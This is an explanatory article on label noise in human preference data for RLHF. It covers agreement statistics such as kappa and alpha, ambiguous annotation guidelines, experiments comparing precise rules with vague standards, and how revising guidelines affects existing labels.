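# Annotator experience, guideline versions and label noise in human feedback for AI training

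## How human labels train AI models, and how noise in them is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers of chat assistants use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an answer is helpful or a story engaging. People compare or grade a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. The people who judge the outputs are called annotators, and most are paid contractors. Each judgment they record is a label, and their written instructions for judging are the guidelines. Some labels are wrong, and a model trained on them can learn the errors, so developers want to know how reliable their labels are. They mostly measure how often annotators agree with one another, which is simple to compute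 but easy to misinterpret.

### From a comparison to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the whole procedure to InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Annotators then ranked four to nine outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Each pair yields a preference label, a judgment of which response is better.

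The reward model learns from these pairs. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, and training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the other. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests, converts the gap into a probability of winning. In the last step, OpenAI trained InstructGPT by trial and error on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model alone scored the answers, so the annotators' judgments reached the assistant in this step only through that model.

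Each example in a preference dataset needs at least a prompt, two responses and a mark for the preferred one, according to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024). The mark is relative, because both responses may be wrong and the annotator still has to choose the less bad one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF.

Annotators can also grade outputs one at a time. For InstructGPT, they gave each output an overall rating from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions, such as whether it made facts up. But people use rating scales differently. An earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), started with ratings from 1 to 10 and dropped them. Two good annotators would often put outputs in roughly the same order but score them differently, and scores drifted as annotators adjusted to the changing outputs.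 *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports wide differences among experts judging aesthetic quality. One annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. When the experts compared pairs instead, their rankings agreed more closely.

Asking annotators how much better the preferred response is recovers some of this information. Lambert describes five-step scales, which allow a tie, and eight-step scales, which don't, though developers often reduce ratings on either to "A" or "B" before training. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a six-step scale and two labelling companies for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset. Scale AI's annotators most often chose "better", while Translated's annotators most often gave ratings near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their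 annotators differently, but add that Translated's prompts may have been easier, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Who writes the guidelines and who applies them

Annotators rarely write the instructions they apply. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few annotators to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. Their goal was summaries as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired annotators because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. The instructions listed six qualities, beginning with whether a summary captures the essence of the post, and gave more weight to those nearer the top. According to the instructions,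 there was no firm rule for trading one quality against another, and annotators would learn how to do so through practice and feedback.

Commercial collection puts more people between those who write the labelling guidelines and the annotators who read them. According to Lambert, the buyer and the labelling company agree on a detailed document of priorities and corner cases. The company then delivers labels in weekly batches, often over about six weeks, and the first weeks serve partly as calibration. InstructGPT's roughly 40 annotators could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions.

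### What counts as noise

Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and the labels that annotators would give if they correctly applied the intended guidelines. Suppose the guideline writers want annotators to penalise unsupported claims, but write "penalise false claims". An annotator who follows that wording exactly will pass an unsupported claim that happens to be true. Her label is noise even though she made no mistake, because the writers wanted the claim penalised.

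Random noise has no pattern across items and comes from causes such as misclicks, lapses of attention and near-ties between responses. Shen and colleagues model it by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in each preference label with a fixed probability p. Systematic noise biases labels in one direction on a recognisable kind of item. For example, if annotators favour the longer response whenever they cannot check the facts, their errors will be concentrated on technical questions. Collecting more labels per item helps against random noise, because independent errors tend to cancel in a majority vote, but it does little against systematic noise, because the extra annotators share the same bias.

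The labels in the 2019 OpenAI project contained systematic error. Annotators preferred summaries that copied sentences from the source, and Stiennon and colleagues later reported that the resulting model wrote summaries that the annotators rated highly but the researchers thought were fairly poor. A reward model trained on such labels can predict them well and still be a poor measure of what the researchers wanted.

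### Applying a rule and giving an opinion

All this assumes that somebody has a correct label in mind. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of task. In the prescriptive paradigm, annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, as when a social media company wants posts labelled according to its content policy. In the descriptive paradigm, annotators report their own beliefs, and the dataset works like a very detailed survey.

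Disagreement means different things in prescriptive and descriptive tasks. In a prescriptive task, it shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, either of which needs fixing. In a descriptive task, two people may disagree and both be right about what they think. Annotators still click carelessly, but no outside standard separates a careless click from an unusual opinion. Röttger and colleagues argue that agreement on such tasks can at best show how subjective the task is, not how good the annotators or the dataset are.

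They illustrated the contrast with 60 annotators, split at random into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group asked for its personal feeling agreed 73.90% of the time. The group asked to apply criteria, with detailed guidelines, agreed 93.72% of the time. A third group was asked the criteria question with only a short definition and agreed 72.50% of the time, no more than the first. The distinction also applies to preference labels, but the size of the gap may not, because these annotators chose between two labels for hate speech rather than between two long answers.

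Some preference datasets clearly record opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) set out to capture differing preferences and had at least 10 people label each of 2,582 prompts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which answer they would want to receive, and when the same people were asked again three days later, they chose the same side in only 68.0% of cases. Much of the labelling used to train assistants is harder to classify. InstructGPT's annotators received detailed instructions but were also told to use their best judgment. Röttger and colleagues call such mixed data an undesirable middle ground because it neither records a range of beliefs properly nor encodes one belief consistently. Some of the disagreement in it is error and some is taste. The records seldom help to separate the two because annotators usually don't note which guideline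 they relied on for each item, a gap that *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes to close.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same item the same label. The plainest measure is a percentage: if two annotators label 100 pairs and choose the same response in 76, they agree 76% of the time. But two people tossing coins would agree on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

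κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator used each label just as often but chose without regard to the item. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Chance agreement, p_e, depends on how often each annotator uses each label. If both annotators choose A half the time and B the other half, they match by chance on A in 25% of cases and on B in another 25%, so p_e is 0.50. If both choose A 80% of the time, p_e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

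| Of 100 pairs | Each picks A half the time | Each picks A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 38 | 68 |
| Both pick B | 38 | 8 |
| They differ | 24 | 24 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.25 |

Observed agreement is 76% in both columns, but kappa is lower in the second because the annotators mostly disagree on the rare label, even though they mostly agree on the common one. Each annotator picks B 20 times, and the other makes the same choice in only 8 of those cases. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an assistant should use what it remembers of a user's preferences, reports an extreme case from one of its quality checks. Two annotators agreed on 97.75% of judgments, the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, and kappa was −0.010. This doesn't mean the annotators were bad, because there were almost no exceptions to the common label on which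 they could have shown agreement.

This is less of a worry for ordinary preference pairs. If developers shuffle which response appears as A, annotators choose A about half the time and chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then twice the agreement minus one, so 73% agreement gives 0.46. In the hate-speech experiment, the opinion group had nearly the same agreement, 73.90%, but a kappa of only 0.20 (using Fleiss' version, for more than two annotators), because one label was much more common than the other. Agreement percentages are therefore not comparable between tasks with different label balances.

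Plain kappa treats all disagreements between graded labels as equal, however far apart the grades are. Quadratic weighting instead penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance. *HelpSteer2* (2024), whose annotators graded responses from 0 to 4, uses it for this reason, so 0 against 4 counts sixteen times as much as 0 against 1. Reading a weighted kappa like a plain one makes agreement look better than it is. If two annotators use all five grades equally often, give the same grade to half the items and differ by one grade on the other half, their plain kappa is 0.375 and their quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.875. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of these measures, think weighted coefficients may suit many labelling tasks better, but warn that their values are even harder to interpret.

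Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and the user chooses how far apart to count two labels. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.59 for 400 comparisons of a caregiving assistant's responses, with a tie counted as halfway between the two preferences.

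### From agreement to an error rate

What a developer really wants is the share of wrong labels. Agreement gives it only with the help of assumptions. Suppose each pair has a right answer and two annotators each err with probability e, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.73

The solution below one half is e ≈ 0.16. So 73% agreement would mean that each annotator mislabels about one pair in six.

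The 16% error estimate depends more than it seems to on the assumption that the annotators err independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they are equally accurate, the 27% disagreement adds 13.5 percentage points to each one's error rate. The pairs that both get wrong add to it too, but agreement data can't distinguish these from pairs that both get right. Under independence, they add 0.16 × 0.16, or about 2.6 points. If a shared misreading of the guidelines instead makes both annotators wrong on a tenth of the pairs, and they err independently on the rest, the same 73% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 27%. If they share every misreading and make no other errors, they agree 100% of the time but are wrong wherever a misreading affects the label.

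The calculation fails when there is no right answer. If 84% of people prefer one response in every pair and 16% prefer the other, two people chosen at random will agree about 73% of the time. The formula still gives an error rate of 16%, although nobody has made an error and 16% is just the share of people who hold the minority preference.

Agreement measures how consistently annotators label the same items. When they are applying a rule, low agreement is good evidence of a problem, since two different labels can't both be correct. High agreement is much weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because annotators may all misread the rule in the same way. To catch a shared misreading, a developer has to compare the labels with a standard from outside the group.

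### Published agreement figures

The most familiar agreement figures come from two older projects. In the 2022 InstructGPT work, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group, which had not gone through the screening test and produced no training data, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3 ± 1.3%. In the 2020 summarisation project, annotators agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time on comparisons between summaries from a single model, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. These ranges overlap, so the figures don't establish that annotators agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other. The disagreement among researchers does show that the reference standard was itself unreliable. Across the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimate that annotators agreed with researchers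 73 ± 3% of the time.

Agreement varied a good deal with difficulty. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking a majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Most pairs therefore probably had one summary that most people would judge better, and individuals fairly often failed to pick it. If each person independently made errors about 17% of the time, voting would raise agreement to roughly 78%, close to the observed 77%. If people had instead chosen at random on a large share of the pairs and all agreed on the rest, voting would not have raised agreement. The project still usually collected only one label per comparison, so that it could cover more comparisons.

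Recent figures for raw agreement on comparable tasks are similar. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts with at least a master's degree compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. Kappa was higher for law (0.503) than for the arts (0.348). The team deliberately kept pairs of two good reports and dropped easy contrasts, which lowers agreement. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between human annotators on 300 samples. The lowest of these figures comes from *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), in which people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118.

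Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% figure as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on the labels. That bound looks too low, because their final labels are majority votes, and a model can match a majority more often than two individuals match each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while two humans matched each other 56.0% of the time on the same task.

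By far the highest figure is the quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. The weighting raises this figure, and so does the data cleaning that Wang and colleagues did before computing it. From three to five labels per item, they kept the three that agreed best, then discarded items where even those three lay more than two steps apart. Even random labels would agree better after such a selection. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports the effect of each cleaning step for the predecessor dataset. Kappa reached 0.843 after the team removed outlying labels and items with a wide spread, and 0.878 after it also dropped items whose average was a tie. The original HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings started at 0.465 and rose to 0.706 after at least two rounds of human review. The cleaned figures describe the data that the reward model learns from, but 0.465 better reflects how consistently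 people applied the guidelines in the first place.

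## How unclear guidelines lead to inconsistent labels

Nobody can write guidelines that cover every item. When annotators reach an item that the guidelines don't settle, they still have to record a label, so they decide for themselves how to label it. If they decide differently, their labels will be inconsistent, even though they all read the guidelines and tried to follow them.

### From a gap in the guidelines to a noisy label

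Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, illustrate an underspecified task with a prompt from the HelpSteer2 dataset: "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a database program that people often operate by typing commands into a text window. In one response, the model introduced itself as a server and called itself robust and scalable. In the other, it agreed to pretend, printed the "postgres=#" that PostgreSQL displays when it is ready for a command, and asked "Now what?" Each response fits a sensible reading of the prompt.

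Guidelines that only ask annotators to choose the more helpful response are enough when one response is wrong or off topic, but not when the choice depends on what the user wanted and that isn't clear from the prompt. The guideline writers could have closed this gap by telling annotators, for example, to assume the most literal reading or to favour a response that checks what the user meant.

Without such an instruction, annotators make up their own rules. Suppose Ana, a programmer, decides that pretending to be something means behaving like it, so she picks the response with the command prompt. Ben, who has never used a database, decides that more information is more helpful, so he picks the self-description. Each will probably reuse the same rule on similar prompts, because that is quicker than thinking the question through again. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux,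 Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) raises the possibility that people working under vague instructions do this. For example, someone labelling depictions of violence might decide to count every image of a bleeding person. The annotators in the study did speed up with practice, which fits the idea but doesn't prove it.

Ana and Ben now each label consistently, but their labels differ from each other's. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If each keeps to one meaning, all three will repeat their own labels when they see the same items again. A check of intra-annotator agreement, which is how often one person gives the same item the same label twice, will not detect the difference between them.

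In a hypothetical dataset, one prompt in ten is ambiguous. Half the annotators follow Ana's rule and half follow Ben's, and the two rules always favour different responses on these prompts. The guideline writers would have chosen Ana's rule. If the developer assigns pairs at random and collects one label for each, half the labels on ambiguous prompts are wrong, or 5% of the dataset. Nobody notices the errors, because no pair has a second label to compare with the first. Ben's errors are systematic, but they look random across the dataset because he received ambiguous pairs by chance.

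Collecting three labels per pair would show that annotators disagree, but a majority vote would favour the more common private rule. If 80% of annotators share Ben's rule, his response wins about 90% of the majority votes, and the noise becomes systematic across the whole dataset. Two random annotators would also agree on 68% of the ambiguous pairs, up from 50%.

Practitioners describe similar problems in other labelling work. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts about labelling images and sensor data for automated driving. One expert said that guidelines didn't strictly define which pedestrians were "relevant" and that annotators interpreted the word differently, and recalled doubts about whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted. Another said that nobody can write explicit guidelines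 for unforeseen scenarios. Longer guidelines may not solve this either. An annotation expert complained that annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages to understand the guidelines. The interviews show that these problems occur, but not how many labels they affect.

### Precise rules and vague standards

Laux and colleagues tested how different instructions affect labels. They recruited 307 people online and randomly assigned each to one of three sets of instructions. Everyone judged the same 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for a wheelchair user. The instructions drew on the legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule fixes the details in advance, like a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, while a standard leaves them to judgment, like a ban on excessive speed.

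| Instructions | What annotators read | Accuracy | Said the instructions "helped a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A wheelchair user must be able to enter without another person's help | 74.9% | 43% |
| Incomplete rules | No steps, but a small doorstep or kerb passes if technically necessary; ramps must be easy to use and safe | 76.8% | 40% |
| Rules | No steps, but a doorstep or kerb of up to 2 cm passes; ramps must be easy to use and safe, and have a handrail | 85.6% | 56% |

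The full rules raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points over the standard. The incomplete rules raised it by only two, although annotators spent about as long on each image as they did with the full rules.

Annotators took about 15% longer per image under the full rules (2.95 seconds) than under the standard (2.56 seconds). At those speeds, an hour of work yields about 1,045 correct labels and 176 wrong ones under the rules, compared with 1,053 correct and 353 wrong under the standard. The rules therefore halve the number of wrong labels per hour with almost no loss of correct ones, though this leaves out the time spent writing the rules.

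The size of the accuracy gain depends on how the researchers defined a correct label. One of them had labelled the photographs using the same rules that the rules group received. An annotator working under the standard could reasonably pass a gentle ramp without a handrail, but the researchers counted that answer as wrong. Laux and colleagues reply that even the rules group made errors, that the rules came from building codes in Germany, where most of the entrances were, and that personal interpretations of accessibility are unwelcome. These are good reasons for using the rules, but the experiment still measures how far annotators depart from the writers' intentions when the instructions leave out some of the criteria. It is weaker evidence about which group was better at recognising an entrance that a wheelchair user could get through.

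The experiment also tested pay. Half the annotators were offered a £3 bonus on top of a base payment of £4.50 if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen labels were correct. Those offered the bonus reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the rest. Within the instruction groups, the difference was statistically significant only for the group given the full rules, where annotators offered the bonus reached 86.7%. The bonus also made people slower, with an average of 3.14 seconds per image compared with 2.47.

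One plausible explanation is that extra care helps only when people know what to look for. An annotator working under the standard can study a ramp at length and still not learn that the missing handrail counts. Consistent with this, slower annotators were more accurate under the full rules but not under the other instructions.

In the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, too, annotators agreed far more when they had detailed guidelines than when they had a short definition. But both tasks had two possible labels and criteria that guidelines could state fairly completely. A preference label often requires an annotator to weigh accuracy against length or tone across two long answers, and no rule for doing that is as exact as "2 cm". Clearer guidelines should help with preference labels too, but neither experiment shows by how much.

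### What annotators of preference pairs disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement in two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with labels from four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response separately, so the researchers inferred preferences from the difference in scores. They used individual labels, including those for HelpSteer2 pairs that the original team had dropped because of high disagreement.

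The researchers called a pair of responses diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless everyone had at most a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes.

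| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
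| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. Underspecified prompts played a part in roughly a fifth of the diverging pairs, or about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read at most 150 pairs from each dataset, so these shares are uncertain by at least six percentage points either way.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error. The data support a weaker conclusion because nobody asked the annotators for their reasons. Instead, three of the researchers inferred the causes from the text, and they agreed with one another only moderately (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

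The categories also describe how the two responses differ, not why annotators chose differently. Two annotators who disagree over length may have different tastes, or they may both be guessing what the developer wants. If the developer later adds a rule to prefer the shorter of two equally informative answers, choosing the longer one becomes a mistake rather than a matter of taste. The shares therefore show where the guidelines left room for choice, but not how much of that room the writers intended.

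Developers can choose among several reasonable policies for ambiguous prompts, such as having the model ask what the user meant or answer several readings at once. Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as judges tend to favor the second. On underspecified prompts, a judge model gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. The study also found six ambiguous prompts in the WildBench benchmark where a model had asked for clarification, and it lost in five of them. Six cases are weak evidence, but if a developer doesn't specify a policy, the judges' preferences will still set one by default, whether the judges are people or models.

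### Telling confusion from a difference of opinion

Counting disagreements doesn't show whether annotators were confused by the guidelines or really held different opinions, so researchers have tried changing the conditions to see which disagreements remain.

The most direct approach is to improve the guidelines before the main labelling, which also avoids a dataset in which some labels follow the old text and some the new. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators labelled about 50 pilot items, raised questions, and worked under revised guidelines from then on. Five people then labelled each item independently. All five gave different labels in only about 1% of cases, which the researchers took as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement.

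The 1% figure can't show that the pilot worked, because five annotators rarely choose five different labels even when they choose at random. With five labels to choose from, it happens in about 4% of cases. If a gap in the guidelines has led annotators to adopt two different rules of their own, they will split three to two or four to one, and never five ways. The pilot was still a sensible step.

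Disagreement between annotators is more informative when many people label the same item. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives an example from natural language inference, where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. Of 100 annotators, 82 said that "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a statement that technological advances generally come in waves, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. The contradiction label could easily be a mistake, but the 17 neutral labels probably aren't all mistakes, because the answer depends on whether a claim about technology in general also covers electronics. Preference datasets rarely have 100 labels per item, so developers can seldom see a split this clearly.

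#### Changing the format

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether the same items cause disagreement when the question changes. They took 720 items from a preference dataset published by Anthropic, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Their 33 annotators were taking a graduate computer science course and had an hour of training. The annotators judged "quality" under deliberately generic instructions that didn't define the term.

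Two annotators labelled each item, and each of them did so in two formats at different times. In one format, they rated single responses from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose between two responses, or neither, and marked how large the difference was. Agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. Unlike the expert ratings of aesthetic quality described earlier, this experiment provides no evidence that comparisons are more reliable.

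Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two labels were at least three steps apart. Most items that were ambiguous in one format were not ambiguous in the other. On a scale where 0 means no shared items and 1 means identical sets, the overlap was 0.25. Unrelated sets of the same sizes would overlap by roughly 0.11 to 0.16, so the items themselves seem to matter only a little. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

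Their comparison can't fully support that, because random lapses would also produce a low overlap. With only two labels per item, one careless click can make an item look ambiguous, and the next careless click will fall on a different item. Having the same people label twice in the same format would have shown how much of the change came from the format.

Dsouza and Kovatchev converted annotators' single ratings into preferences and found that these matched the same annotators' choices in the comparison format 60% of the time. Two different annotators agreed almost as often within the comparison format (59%), although weighted kappa was somewhat higher for the same person (0.50 against 0.40). This complicates the story of Ana and Ben, because people who receive only the word "quality" may not settle on a firm private rule, or may settle on a different one for each format.

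#### Asking the same person again

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some recorded preferences aren't genuine. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes. They distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time, and from measurement artifacts, such as a high score from someone who didn't read the response. The remaining answers are genuine preferences, which should stay the same when the question is repeated later or reworded.

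The researchers searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, and found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. This classification is partly circular, because they treated the lack of any plausible reason for a preference as a sign of a non-attitude, and so classed every greeting as one. They also selected only inconsistent cases, so their results can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

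*PluriHarms* (2026) tested how wording affects people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. For prompts judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. However, this result comes from only three pairs of prompts, and a single researcher judged whether they were equivalent.

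Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. They measured consistency by comparing how much each annotator's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much that person's ratings varied across random sets. Annotators with less variation within themes counted as more consistent, and they rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

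There are reasons to treat the 18.6% with caution. A theme can contain both mild and extreme prompts, so an annotator who carefully tells them apart will look inconsistent by this measure. In an appendix that simulates votes among five annotators, using only the more consistent half flipped the result for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped it for 11. Some flips are expected whenever five people vote on a borderline prompt. Finally, PluriHarms contains prompts but no model responses, so its labels are harm ratings, not preference labels.

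Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections. They argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistency, which persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with wording and type of content. They also argue that the errors don't average out over many labels, because inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms tended to give lower harm ratings.

A more technical objection is that a statistical model with separate settings for each annotator could account for the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist. But they argue that an answer with no opinion behind it should be thrown out, while an answer that depends on wording still contains some information, and that a single noise setting would treat both alike. If repeated testing is too expensive, they say, developers can repeat a small share of items. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds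 $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

The paper concedes more to two other objections. It accepts that human feedback may matter less as developers train models on tasks that a program can check, although people's judgments remain central to safety training and evaluation. It also leaves open how common these problems are in practice and whether filtering annotators produces a better reward model. Without evidence that filtering helps, the paper makes a good case for testing annotators' consistency but not yet for discarding the labels of those who do badly.

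Repeating items would not flag Ana or Ben, because each labels consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently for different groups. A simpler check would be to tell Ben which reading the developer intended and have him label the PostgreSQL pair again. If he changes his label, he was confused about the guidelines. If he understands the intended reading and still finds the self-description more helpful, he has a different opinion.

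### Judging one rule at a time

Asking which response is more helpful combines several questions, and annotators can weight them differently. Developers can instead ask about one rule at a time. In 2022, DeepMind did this for Sparrow, a dialogue assistant, by dividing good behaviour into separate written rules and asking annotators whether a response broke a particular one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists labels for individual rules among the remedies for conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness.

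Ana and Ben would probably agree on whether either response in the PostgreSQL pair contains a false statement, but they would still disagree on whether each response does what the user asked. Splitting the judgment confines the ambiguity to one question, so the developer can see where the guidelines need work and still use the other answers.

Single rules can be ambiguous too. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a test of a 56-rule constitution, a written list of principles for a model's behaviour. Five language models judged whether responses complied with individual rules, and for many of the rules at least one judge disagreed with the others. Some judges interpreted a rule broadly and others narrowly, depending on both the model and the rule. Disagreement fell when the researchers added guidance on how to interpret the rules.

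The judges were models, so the amount of disagreement doesn't carry over to human annotators. But models don't get tired or skip the instructions, so the wording of the guidelines is a more likely cause. The remedy, telling annotators which way to lean when in doubt, looks useful for people as well. One such sentence covers many cases that guideline writers can't foresee.

### Whether detailed rules suppress legitimate judgment

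Annotators can also agree because the guidelines gave them no choice. If the guideline writers decide how to read every ambiguous prompt, annotators will produce the same labels, and the dataset won't show that reasonable users want different things. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when several interpretations are valid, the method of pooling labels determines which of them a model can learn from. Detailed rules limit the interpretations earlier, before annotators label anything. After a majority vote, the developer can still go back to the individual labels, but a rule that forbids a minority reading prevents anyone from recording it.

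The objection is most serious where the annotators know more than the guideline writers. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that experts who assessed the safety of AI in mental health disagreed, and attributes this to their different clinical philosophies, which averaging can't reconcile. A rule that imposed one philosophy would raise agreement without making the labels more correct. Laux and colleagues, whose experiment favoured rules, accept that rules are a poor choice where varied views are valuable or where annotators should use their own expertise.

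Defenders of detailed rules answer that much of the disagreement between annotators isn't valuable. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that if annotators disagree only because they interpret "helpful" differently, a developer who tailors models to each of them is responding to a misunderstanding. Developers may also want one policy for everyone, even on questions where people differ. Zhang and colleagues, who defend diverging preferences, give the example of a model that refuses a request if any user would consider it unsafe.

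Vague guidelines also preserve annotators' opinions poorly. The dataset records Ana's and Ben's labels on the PostgreSQL pair as one vote for each response, without showing that they were answering different questions. A developer who wants the assistant to ask for clarification should say so in the guidelines. If the developer doesn't yet know what users want, they should ask annotators how they read the prompt as well as which response they prefer, and keep the individual answers.

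## What happens to a dataset when the guidelines change

Developers often discover gaps in their guidelines only after annotators have started work. If they then revise the guidelines, the dataset will contain labels from before and after the change, and the labels alone don't show which are which. Some revisions leave the earlier labels valid, but others make them inconsistent with the later ones.

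### Clarifications and modifications

A guideline version is a dated, numbered and frozen copy of the guidelines. Changes between versions can be clarifications or modifications. A clarification, such as an extra example of a rule that everyone was already applying correctly, explains a rule without contradicting any existing label. A modification makes some earlier labels wrong. For example, if the writers decide that annotators should now choose the more truthful response over the more helpful one, an annotator who carefully followed the old rule will have chosen the wrong response in some pairs.

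Whether a change is a clarification or a modification depends on what annotators did before it, so the wording alone doesn't settle it. In the PostgreSQL example, Ana and Ben each followed a private rule. Suppose the writers wanted Ana's rule all along and now add it to the guidelines. They may regard this as a clarification, since their intentions haven't changed. But the added rule contradicts Ben's labels, so for the dataset it is a modification, and somebody has to review the old labels. Ben's labels were noise before the change too, but nobody had a written rule to check them against.

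Something similar can happen with rules that look purely technical. Zhou, Newbury and colleagues (2025), in *EvidenceOutcomes*, had three people mark the clinical trial outcomes reported in 500 published abstracts, and then made three changes to the guidelines. One allowed more flexibility with words like "improvement", and another set out when "from baseline" belongs to an outcome. The third, which the researchers describe as clarifying, dealt with "or" in phrases such as "grade 3 or worse". The researchers then revised the annotations in the 500 abstracts to match the new version, even though all three changes look minor.

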